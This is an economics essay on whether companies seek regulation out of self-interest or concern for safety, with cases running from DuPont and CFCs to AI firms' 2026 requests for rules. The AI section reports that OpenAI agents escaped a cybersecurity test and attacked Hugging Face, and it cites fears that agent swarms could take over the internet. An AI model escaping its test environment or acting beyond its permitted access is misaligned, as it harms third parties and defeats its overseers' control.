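The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50 percent cut in CFC production by 2000. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Less than a week later DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end production by 2000, and the ozone layer has since begun to recover. The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, treats the response to ozone depletion as a success that can inform other policies.

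#### Profit or evidence

DuPont's managers said that science alone had determined the company's 1988 decision. One of them told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week it was made. That may be true and still reveal little, because the company had already committed itself to substitutes in 1986, as Maxwell and Briscoe point out. The managers had considered the commercial side by then.

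DuPont's CFC patents expired in the 1940s, four decades before the company supported a limit on CFCs, according to *Ethics of Du Pont’s CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998). The popular claim that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were about to expire doesn't fit these dates. DuPont officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence. The company's interest lay in new products that few others could make, and that interest didn't depend on an expiring patent.

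The timing of DuPont's request for regulation doesn't show whether profit or safety motivated it, because the danger and the company's interest changed within about a year of each other. Its positions on the details are more informative. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition away from CFCs, while the EPA wanted 10. In 1991, with substitutes ready to sell, it urged the EPA to go faster. Yet it opposed limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that did less damage to ozone than CFCs. DuPont hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand with them.

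DuPont argued that a ban on HCFCs would delay the move away from CFCs and put more chlorine into the air. That could have been right, so even here it had a safety argument. But its preferences changed as its products did, as a profit-seeking company's would. It later accepted limits on the most harmful HCFCs.

Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests, and that the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation also shaped the result. DuPont officials helped them, and their account of the commercial reasoning is detailed, but unlike McDaniel and Malone they do not quote a set of private memos. They call DuPont and the environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy", which closely resembles Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. They see such coalitions as an opportunity because some companies in an industry usually gain more from a rule than others,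 so regulators can look for the likely winners and recruit them.

DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Congress put a windfall tax on CFCs, which took some of the profit from their rising price, and in 1990 voted for an eventual ban on the most widely used HCFC. Electronics companies, which bought the most profitable of the remaining CFCs, switched to cleaning their circuit boards with water or stopped cleaning them instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement. These setbacks show that lawmakers can accept a company's help in passing a rule and still take back part of its profit, but they don't change what DuPont expected in 1986.

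### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Two months later the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a strict privacy law, took effect. In March 2019 a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. About two weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg asked governments to take a more active role in regulating the internet.

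Zuckerberg's article, which Facebook republished as *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet* (Zuckerberg, 2019), argued that companies should not have to decide alone which speech is harmful. It asked for rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability, which means letting people move their data between services. *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet* (Meyer, 2019) called this a huge shift from Facebook's position a few years earlier.

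Zuckerberg's four requests would have affected Facebook's rivals differently. He wanted more countries to adopt privacy laws like the GDPR. Facebook already had to follow the GDPR in Europe, so complying with similar laws elsewhere would have cost it less than it would have cost a company starting from nothing. Similar laws would also have spared Facebook from following a different one in each country. Common standards for removing harmful content would have favoured a company that already employed thousands of moderators.

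Data portability could have hurt Facebook by making it easier to leave, but the loss might have been small, because a person who moves her photographs to a new social network still has friends on the old one. A rule requiring Facebook to let its users exchange messages with people on other networks would have threatened it more.

Facebook later ran advertisements calling for new internet rules, and in March 2021 Zuckerberg proposed changing Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, a 1996 provision that generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. He told a House committee that large platforms should keep this protection only if they could show that they had systems for finding and removing unlawful content. Under his proposal, they would not be liable if those systems missed a particular post.

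Facebook had such systems, so it could probably have met the condition at little extra cost. Donald Trump and Joe Biden had both called for repealing Section 230 in 2020, which would have exposed Facebook to far more lawsuits. The proposal therefore looks defensive. Zuckerberg also suggested that the standard could depend on a platform's size, which is some evidence against the idea that he wanted to burden small rivals. But he left the details to an outside body, so this vague suggestion committed Facebook to nothing. Congress had adopted neither this proposal nor a general privacy law by the end of 2022.

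Evidence about Zuckerberg's motive comes mostly from his public statements. He had acknowledged in 2018 that large companies can find rules easier to follow, so he knew the rules he requested might help Facebook. But the scandals also gave him real reasons to want someone else to make decisions about speech.

### Bankman-Fried's bill

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, campaigned in 2022 for the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. Congress was writing rules for the industry after a crash in crypto prices, and the head of an industry association called him and FTX the "driving force" behind this bill, according to Fortune (2022). It would have required trading platforms to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and protect customers' assets, Thomson Reuters reported, and critics said it would do so at the expense of the Securities and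 Exchange Commission. Bankman-Fried gave at least $26,600 to one of its two main sponsors and $8,700 to the other, according to CoinDesk's *The ‘SBF Bill’* (2022). Supporters of decentralised finance, in which software replaces exchanges like FTX, tried to delay the bill, according to The Block's *DeFi advocates push back against FTX-backed crypto bill*. Bankman-Fried replied in October that he would not support it if he thought it endangered decentralised finance. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. The commodities commission's chairman said the bill could have prevented the collapse, according to Blockworks' *SBF-Backed Crypto Bill Could Have Prevented FTX Catastrophe, CFTC Chair Says*. Senator Michael Bennet asked why FTX would lobby for a bill "it could never comply with", according to CoinMarketCap's *Sam Bankman-Fried Lobbied For Regulatory Bill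 That Would Have Killed FTX*. Bankman-Fried may have wanted a friendly regulator, a trustworthy reputation or both, and may have expected to hide or replace the money missing from FTX. His own explanation is weak evidence, because a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Timing | Cost to rivals | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | After Mattel's recalls and the law that followed | Higher testing cost per toy for small makers | Empty |
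| Tobacco | After a court victory, under a Congress that Philip Morris expected to be lenient | Limits on advertising and new products, which favoured Marlboro | Internal documents about image, lawsuits and harsher rules |
| Refrigerants | After the ozone hole, when CFC profits were low | Small producers lacked the technology for substitutes | Officials' accounts and the profit DuPont expected from substitutes |
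| Social media | After Cambridge Analytica and the Christchurch attack | Empty | Empty |
| Crypto | During a crash in prices, before FTX failed | Empty | Empty |

The motive cells for toys, social media and crypto are empty because the evidence is an application, public statements and donations, which a company could make for several reasons. The cost cells for social media and crypto are empty because Congress did not pass the rules, so nobody could measure what they would have cost the companies' rivals.

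## What share prices and counts of new companies show

Besides studying famous cases, economists have tested the protection explanation on whole industries. If it is right, news of a rule should raise the share prices of the companies that gain from it, small competitors should lose market share, and fewer new companies should start.

### Investors and the cotton dust rule

Breathing cotton dust can cause byssinosis, a lung disease. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its limit on dust in American textile mills. The limit took effect in 1980, and the Supreme Court upheld it in June 1981.

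Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, used OSHA's cotton dust rule to test whether regulation can raise the profits of some companies that have to obey it. They examined the monthly share returns of 14 textile companies over twelve months around the rule's arrival in 1980. According to Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995) in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, the shares of both cotton and man-made fibre companies did better than the market's movements would predict.

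Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, reached a very different result. They studied daily returns around 17 events in the rule's history and found that no single event moved textile shares significantly. Their best estimate for all the events together was that cotton companies lost about 23 percent of their market value, and larger companies had no advantage.

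The length of the period can explain much of the disagreement. Over twelve months, share prices also react to other news about the textile trade. Share prices within one industry tend to rise and fall together, so 14 textile companies give much less information than 14 unrelated companies would. Investors had also known about the rule since 1978, so any reaction to the first announcement came before 1980, and a gain in 1980 could partly reflect relief after earlier losses.

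Daily returns leave out most unrelated news, but a small reaction on any one day is still hard to detect. A loss of 23 percent spread evenly over 17 events is about 1.4 percent for each. If cotton shares typically moved 3 percent at random around an event, nobody could pick out a fall of 1.4 percent. Random movements partly cancel when added together, so over 17 events they would typically amount to about 12 percent, and a total fall of 23 percent would stand out, though not beyond doubt. Hughes and colleagues concluded only that investors expected something between an insignificant loss and the full cost that OSHA had originally estimated.

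Their study is the stronger of the two because it covers the whole history of the rule, and it does not support the idea that cotton companies expected to profit. But investors can be wrong about a rule. *Cotton dust regulation* reports that the limit improved workers' health as expected and cost much less than forecast, though still far more than the estimated value of the results.

Feroz and colleagues used company accounts from 1974 to 1991 to compare how much revenue textile and clothing companies earned from their assets, shareholders' capital and other costs, allowing for competition from imports. The companies that survived became more efficient after 1980, and large ones did better than small ones. Mills had mostly complied by buying modern machinery, which may also have lowered their costs.

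This evidence is weak, because the number of companies was already falling before the rule took effect, and the survivors of a shrinking industry would probably look efficient with or without a dust limit. The study also didn't compare the industry with a similar one that wasn't under the rule. Even if the rule ended up helping large mills, a benefit that investors didn't foresee can't be why they asked for it. A later benefit could still explain why large companies stopped trying to change the rule once they had complied, as Viscusi noted.

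### Small plants under pollution laws

Counts of factories show which companies fared worse under a rule, regardless of what investors expected. *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation*, Pashigian's plain account of a study published in 1984, compares the 20 American manufacturing industries that spent the most on pollution control with the 20 that spent the least. He measured spending as a share of value added, which is an industry's sales minus the cost of its materials. Copper producers spent 8.7 percent, while publishers of books and newspapers spent less than 0.1 percent.

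Congress passed strict laws on air pollution in 1970 and water pollution in 1972. In the industries that spent heavily on pollution control, the number of plants rose by 9.3 percent between 1963 and 1967 but fell by 5.9 percent between 1972 and 1977. Value added in these industries still grew faster than in other industries between 1972 and 1977.

Pashigian also divided plants into small, medium and large by number of workers. In the high-spending industries, small plants' share of the market grew from 25 percent in 1958 to 30.2 percent in 1972, then fell back to 25 percent by 1977. In the low-spending industries, small plants gained market share after 1972. He ran a statistical analysis of 220 industries, allowing for energy prices, market growth and workplace safety rules, and estimated that without the environmental laws, small plants in the high-spending industries would have had about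 32 percent of the market in 1977.

A large plant can often spread the cost of a filter over more output. The law also set stricter standards for new plants than for existing ones, which is one of the signs Yandle gives that bootleggers are involved. Both would hurt small plants and newcomers. But the study can't show that large plants earned more, because they paid for pollution control too. Pashigian said he could tell that small plants had done worse than large ones, but not whether the laws had harmed plants of every size.

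He also left open whether the owners of large plants had foreseen this advantage. He found it surprising that nobody had tried to correct it, since Congress usually responds to complaints from small businesses. He expected both these owners and environmental groups to fight an exemption for small plants. Large companies can therefore defend an advantage they never asked for, and a later count of factories would look the same whether or not they had sought it.

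Bartel and Thomas (1987), in *Predation through Regulation*, studied profits and wages instead of the number of plants, and covered workplace safety rules as well as environmental ones. A company's indirect gain is what it makes from its competitors' higher costs, before subtracting its own added costs. In the earlier example, the safety test cost the large company 66 dollars, or 3 dollars on each of its 22 units, yet its profit rose by 84 dollars, so its indirect gain was 150 dollars.

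Bartel and Thomas found a heavier burden on small and Southern firms, which would mean an indirect gain for large firms elsewhere. Pashigian found that workplace safety rules affected plant sizes less than environmental rules did, and he couldn't establish the direction of the safety rules' effect. The case for indirect gains is therefore stronger for pollution laws, though Carpenter and Moss's objection to the word "predation" still applies to them.

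### Do more rules mean fewer new companies?

New establishments, such as shops, offices and factories, made up 13.7 percent of all American establishments in 1980 and 11.7 percent just before the recession that began in 2007. One explanation is that rules have little effect individually but hold back new businesses as they accumulate. Marginal Revolution's *Federal Regulation Is Not the Cause of Declining Dynamism* (2018) compares them to pebbles thrown into a stream, which can dam it once there are enough of them.

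Tabarrok, who wrote that post, had tested this idea with Nathan Goldschlag in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018). They used RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and weights them by industry. McLaughlin and colleagues used a similar count in their study of lobbying. By this measure, waste management faces more than ten times as much regulation as courier services.

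For 75 industries between 1999 and 2013, they estimated the equation

start-up rate = constant + *b* × log(rules) + year effect + industry effect

The start-up rate is the number of new establishments as a percentage of all establishments in the industry. The year effect removes anything that affected every industry at once, such as a recession, and the industry effect removes lasting differences between industries, such as restaurants opening more often than steel mills. The coefficient *b* then measures how an industry's start-up rate changed when its rules grew faster than those of other industries. If rules deter new businesses, *b* should be negative.

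Their estimate of *b* was 0.66, with a standard error of 1.04, so they couldn't distinguish it from zero. Rules from one or two years earlier made no clear difference either. Considered separately, neither rules for a single industry, such as those on explosives in mines, nor general rules, such as the minimum wage, significantly reduced start-ups. The distinction matters for the protection explanation because an industry is more likely to have lobbied for rules of its own.

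Goldschlag and Tabarrok had both expected regulation to matter a great deal. Their result counts against the view that most federal rules protect established companies from newcomers. It counts less against the claim that companies sometimes get such rules, because some rules also help newcomers. They give the example of restaurant hygiene, where people who trust the inspectors may be more willing to try a new restaurant.

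The estimate is also imprecise. The published figures are consistent with effects ranging from a 0.13 percentage point fall in an industry's start-up rate to a 0.26 point rise when its rules increase by 10 percent. The average start-up rate was 10.6 percent.

Goldschlag and Tabarrok's range includes small negative effects like the one James Bailey and Diana Thomas found in *Regulating Away Competition* (2015), which studied the years 1998 to 2011 with an earlier version of the same database. In the version published in 2017, a 10 percent increase in rules went with 0.5 percent fewer new businesses and 0.9 percent less hiring, and the link was stronger for small firms. At the average start-up rate, 0.5 percent fewer new businesses lowers the rate by about 0.05 percentage points, well within that range.

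An effect of this size would explain little of the long decline in the start-up rate, which fell by about 15 percent between 1980 and 2007. In Goldschlag and Tabarrok's data, an industry's rules grew by about 3.3 percent a year on average. At that pace they would grow by about 58 percent in 14 years, which by Bailey and Thomas's estimate would reduce the number of new businesses by between 2 and 3 percent.

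Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse (2020), in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, reran both studies on the same data and reproduced both results. They traced the disagreement to how each study measures new business. Suppose one industry has a start-up rate of 4 percent and another has 10 percent, and new rules deter one founder in twenty in both. The rates fall to 3.8 and 9.5 percent. Bailey and Thomas looked for the same proportional fall in every industry, and would find it here. Goldschlag and Tabarrok looked for the same fall in percentage points, but here the falls are 0.2 and 0.5 points, so a real effect is harder to detect with their method.

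Chambers and colleagues then allowed the effect to depend on an industry's start-up rate. They found a significant negative link and attributed most of the decline during their period to regulation. This conclusion is much bolder than Bailey and Thomas's estimate suggests, and it relies on the assumption that Bailey and Thomas were right about how rules deter founders. The two reruns are more convincing because they don't depend on that assumption.

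Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards (2022), in *Regulation, entrepreneurship, and firm size*, found that a 10 percent increase in an industry's rules was associated with 0.5 percent fewer firms of every size. Employment fell only at small firms, by about 0.6 percent. These results only partly fit the view that large companies gain from regulation at the expense of small ones.

All these studies measure regulation by counting words. Beata Javorcik of Oxford University, who commented on Goldschlag and Tabarrok's study, pointed out that lobbyists may ensure that a strict-sounding rule has little force, or that companies may comply by filing documents and changing nothing else. She also thought that new firms might escape some rules because they are small. Another commentator, Andreas Madestam of Stockholm University, objected that new technology can lead both to more rules and to fewer jobs, so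 researchers who compare industries may mistake the effects of technology for those of regulation, or miss the effects of regulation.

### When high profits stop attracting newcomers

Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), in *The Failure of Free Entry*, asked whether new firms still go to the most profitable industries, because the number of new companies doesn't show whether they start where customers need them most. They measured an industry's prospects by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. A high Q means investors expect good profits from each dollar invested, which should attract new firms.

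Until the late 1990s, American industries with a high Q gained more firms over the following two years than other industries. The relationship then weakened, and by the 2000s it had disappeared. Slower population growth could explain why fewer people start companies, but not this change, because the remaining founders would still have reason to choose the most profitable industries.

Gutiérrez and Philippon considered two other explanations. One was that large-scale production had become more efficient, so small newcomers could no longer compete. They estimated that this advantage had grown very little, and no more in the industries where entry had stopped responding to profit than elsewhere. The other was that entry had become more expensive. They tested measures of technology, access to finance and regulation, and only regulation fitted the data well.

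They then tried to tell whether the rules served the public or the companies:

- Where rules increased, small firms grew more slowly than large ones and opened fewer new establishments.
- Before 2000, large changes in regulation made no difference to the profits of established companies. After 2000, profits rose significantly after such changes.
- Lobbying, which large firms do most of, also hurt small firms relative to large ones, and the harm was greatest where heavy lobbying and heavy regulation went together.

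The second finding comes closest to the protection explanation because it covers established companies' earnings as well as their rivals' losses. But it doesn't show that the established companies asked for the rules. An industry's profits can rise after a new rule because customers trust its products more, as in Akerlof's used-car market, or because companies passed on the cost and demand happened to be strong.

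The lobbying result has a similar problem, since companies that are already beating their small rivals can afford more lobbyists. To deal with this, Gutiérrez and Philippon used unexpected changes in companies' spare cash, which affect how much companies can spend on lobbying regardless of which rules are under discussion. But a large company with spare cash can also cut its prices, advertise or buy a competitor, so some of the harm to small firms could have come from these uses of the money rather than from lobbying.

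Gutiérrez and Philippon think their findings explain why earlier studies disagreed, because rules that hurt small companies and spare large ones can have little effect on an average of both. Goldschlag and Tabarrok's figures fit this explanation. In companies with 500 or more workers, job creation was significantly higher where rules had grown. Job losses were higher too, though that estimate was less certain. In companies with fewer than ten workers, the estimated effect on job creation was slightly negative, but the margin of error was too wide to show whether they lost or gained.

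Averages can also hide differences between rules. Suppose a government issues 100 rules. Large companies asked for five of them, and each of those five reduces the number of new businesses in its industry by 10 percent. The other 95 have no effect. The average reduction is 0.5 percent, the same as if every rule had reduced the number by 0.5 percent. Researchers can't separate the two cases with RegData, because it doesn't record who wanted each rule.

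Madestam suggested studying a single law instead. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 added many rules for banks and hardly affected most other industries, so researchers could compare the number of new businesses in finance and elsewhere before and after the law. The same method would work for a rule that companies are known to have requested, if there were a similar industry without the rule. It would measure how much the rule held back newcomers, but researchers would still need the companies' letters, drafts and testimony to learn whether that was the purpose.

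## What AI companies asked for, and when

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the AI safety laws that companies had asked it for, so economists cannot compare conditions before and after such a law. But the requests are public and dated, so economists can check each date against how alarming AI had just become and how much the company stood to gain from a rule.

### A licence in 2023, and a change of mind

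On 16 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. He also asked for safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities, and for independent audits. He said the rules should not slow down small companies or open-source projects.

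Senator Richard Durbin said at a hearing that he could not remember large companies pleading to be regulated. But IBM's representative at the same hearing opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular risky uses. Congress did not create the agency.

At the start of that month, Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and warned about the dangers of AI. A few days later, a leaked memo by a Google engineer warned that free open-source models were catching up with Google and OpenAI. The request therefore came at a time of alarm about AI, and when regulation could have helped established companies by limiting competition from open-source models.

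In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, downloadable model that rivalled OpenAI's. If Altman had wanted licensing mainly to keep out cheap competitors, this gave him more reason to ask for it. Yet in May 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him about a heavy-handed system of government approval before release, Altman called the idea "disastrous". He may have judged that licensing would not stop a Chinese company, or that a new administration hostile to regulation would never introduce it.

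### June and July 2026

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complained that political institutions moved far more slowly than AI, which had gone in four years from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He compared the most capable models with aeroplanes and said that developers should have to put them through technical tests and audits, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that failed. According to Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Amodei also wanted taxes, protections for civil liberties and a more capable state. Some readers online took Amodei's essay as a plea to outlaw his competitors, especially open-source ones.

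The closest precedent for his comparison is the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which did not limit the number of competitors. However, a small AI developer may not be able to afford such a test.

In July, when Altman proposed his American-led certification forum, Washington was also debating Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Headlines about two of them, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, had led to talk of a ban. Nvidia and Microsoft organised a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open models. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), OpenAI signed after a short delay and Anthropic did not.

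Amodei then wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He asked for stricter enforcement of limits on chip exports, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the answers of a competitor's model), and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would apply to Anthropic too, while the other two measures would burden it little and slow its Chinese rivals. His refusal to support a ban is evidence against the protection explanation, because a ban would have removed cheap competitors from the American market. The evidence is only moderate, since supporting a ban would have confirmed what his critics said about him.

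On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published their statement on pacing AI development. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They signed as individuals, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement and its request for government help in developing the tools for a slowdown.

Critics replied that the signatories could stop their own work, that established companies wanted to keep out newcomers, and that China would not wait. The AI Daily Brief complained that company founders and chief scientists had the standing to propose a date, draft criteria or a coalition but had proposed none of these.

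According to the same newsletter, a break-in earlier that month almost certainly prompted the statement. OpenAI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, carrying out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. METR, an independent evaluator, found in an August investigation that about 700 agents had taken part. A Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.2, helped Hugging Face defend itself, which complicates any argument for restricting such models that cites the break-in.

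### Three weeks in September

On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress to pass binding national rules before it adjourned. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists what it wanted:

- Common protocols for testing and independent assessment.
- Stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents.
- Compulsory monitoring for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended.
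- Prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls.
- Compulsory evaluations of alignment that a model must pass before release.

Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) describes this as a reversal, and it was one compared with Altman's answer to Cruz. Stanciuc notes that the European Union had just agreed to cut back a similar set of requirements.

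Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down now. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a more capable swarm of agents might do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

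His plan had three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states. ABC News reports that he ranked these agreements by difficulty, from a ban on uses such as making biological weapons, to tests before release, to a speed limit on self-improving AI.

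The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz also noted that Musk had a commercial connection to Anthropic, which buys a great deal of data centre capacity from his company. Anthropic's head of public policy also asked for a national testing law that would let the government block unsafe models.

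David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know their request was a bid for regulatory capture. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making the case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found no agreement in Washington on what to do, and described OpenAI as the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

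On 21 September OpenAI called for international standards led by the United States. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes a mechanism for aligning national and international standards, and common methods for measuring AI and reporting incidents. Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* that the proposal came after talks between the United States and China and just before Altman's address to the United Nations.

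The government's main answer came on 29 September, when six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies had asked for a law that would bind their competitors. The accord has no enforcement, so it leaves the competitive pressure on them unchanged.

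### Permission to agree

Amodei's second step would need an antitrust exemption if competitors agreed among themselves on how fast to work. A safety motive is a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

Companies can lobby together for a law without an antitrust exemption. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railroads had not broken antitrust law by campaigning jointly for restrictions on trucks. Companies need an exemption only if they want to agree on a limit among themselves, without a law that imposes it on all of them.

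Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without breaking the law. Governments would only have to allow the talks, not take part in them. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that the European Union could not easily grant such a waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill on the idea in July. In September OpenAI asked Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. But Altman also said his company did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety.

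He was right about much of that work. One company can tell another about a dangerous fault, or invite outside evaluators in, without agreeing to produce less. But a shared limit on the rate of progress resembles the output limit in the earlier example, which raised both companies' profits at their customers' expense.

On 21 September, nine days after the endorsements, a class action accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of already making such an agreement. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed, because American courts don't treat similar behaviour by competitors as enough. Four executives praised the same plan in one day, which is suggestive, but each could have done so independently, and none named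 a date or a limit.

The suit also shows why a sincere company might want an antitrust exemption before joining a slowdown. Suppose a joint slowdown delays by six months an improvement worth 5 dollars a month to each of 10 million subscribers. The subscribers lose 300 million dollars, and because American law triples antitrust damages, the companies could owe 900 million, even if the delay prevented a disaster.

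Zephyr Teachout opposes the exemption in The Capitol Forum, arguing that companies can share safety information without it and that a legal cartel would shield each of them from the pressure of possible lawsuits. Investors avoid companies that face large damages, she says, so liability can slow a dangerous project before anyone is hurt. She would strengthen liability, whistleblower protection and state enforcement, so that a captured federal government could not remove every safeguard at once. She sees several reasons for the companies' request, including the potentially trillions of dollars at stake and a technology culture used to having its own rules.

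Her argument is strongest for harms that a company could pay for. A company that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it faces the same penalty whether the damage is ten or a thousand times its value. Courts also can't compensate anyone after the worst outcomes Amodei describes. She does not rely on liability alone, though, and would add new safety laws to existing ones.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. The terms of an exemption would be better evidence of the companies' motives than the request itself. An exemption that covered testing and the pace of training, excluded prices and customers, and expired after a year would be of little use to a cartel.

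### The requests of 30 November

The companies asked again on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. He still considered a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

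The most concrete proposal was a speed limit. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training as well as releases.

That wait would put a leading American company at a disadvantage if foreign competitors didn't also wait. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. One wait could use up most of that lead. Amodei had written in September that the lead over China limited how far democracies could slow down.

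Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman made a vaguer request in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wanted companies to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each new threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the laboratories would agree on these limits, which raises the antitrust problem again.

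The limits would be "evolving", and the memo refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." The proposal gives no number or date, so nobody could tell whether OpenAI had broken it, whereas an inspector could check a 60-day wait.

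Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, again called the plan regulatory capture. He argued that large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs, but the many businesses that build small custom models can't. This is the same problem as in the earlier audit example, and his objection depends on whom the law would cover. Amodei asked for legislation on frontier AI, which need not cover small custom models. A later Congress could still extend it to them, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also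 worry about small models, particularly those that users can download and strip of safeguards.

### The danger clock and the interest clock

If AI companies ask for regulation because they are worried about the technology's dangers, their requests should follow bad news about AI. If they ask out of self-interest, the requests should follow bad news about their business, or come when a rule would preserve their lead.

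| Event | Requests before it | Requests after it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Altman's licence (2023), Amodei's June essay | Employees' statement, all requests of September and November |
| Dispute over Chinese open-weight models, late July | Altman's licence, Amodei's June essay | Amodei's three proposals and the employees' statement in the same week, then all later requests |
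| Anthropic's revenue growth slows, July to September | Altman's licence, Amodei's June essay | The November requests; those of July and September came while it was slowing |
| Anthropic's securities filings, October and 2 November | Everything up to OpenAI's call of 21 September | The November requests |

The break-in can't explain the June essay, which came before it, but it fits the later requests well. Amodei's requests became stricter after the break-in. In June he had asked for tests, in September he asked for a slower pace, and in November he asked for a compulsory wait and a power to stop training. OpenAI's September request is harder to interpret because the company had reason to fear a harsher law as well as another accident. Its own agents had carried out the attack, and the Senate was looking into it by 10 September.

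Public alarm also gave the companies a defensive reason to ask for regulation. Jacob Coxon resigned a few days before Amodei's essay appeared, and Anthropic had just published a report on criminal uses of its own model. Trent (2026) calls the timing "not subtle" in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Berkowitz adds that legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. A company that feared such a ban would have asked for something milder that week.

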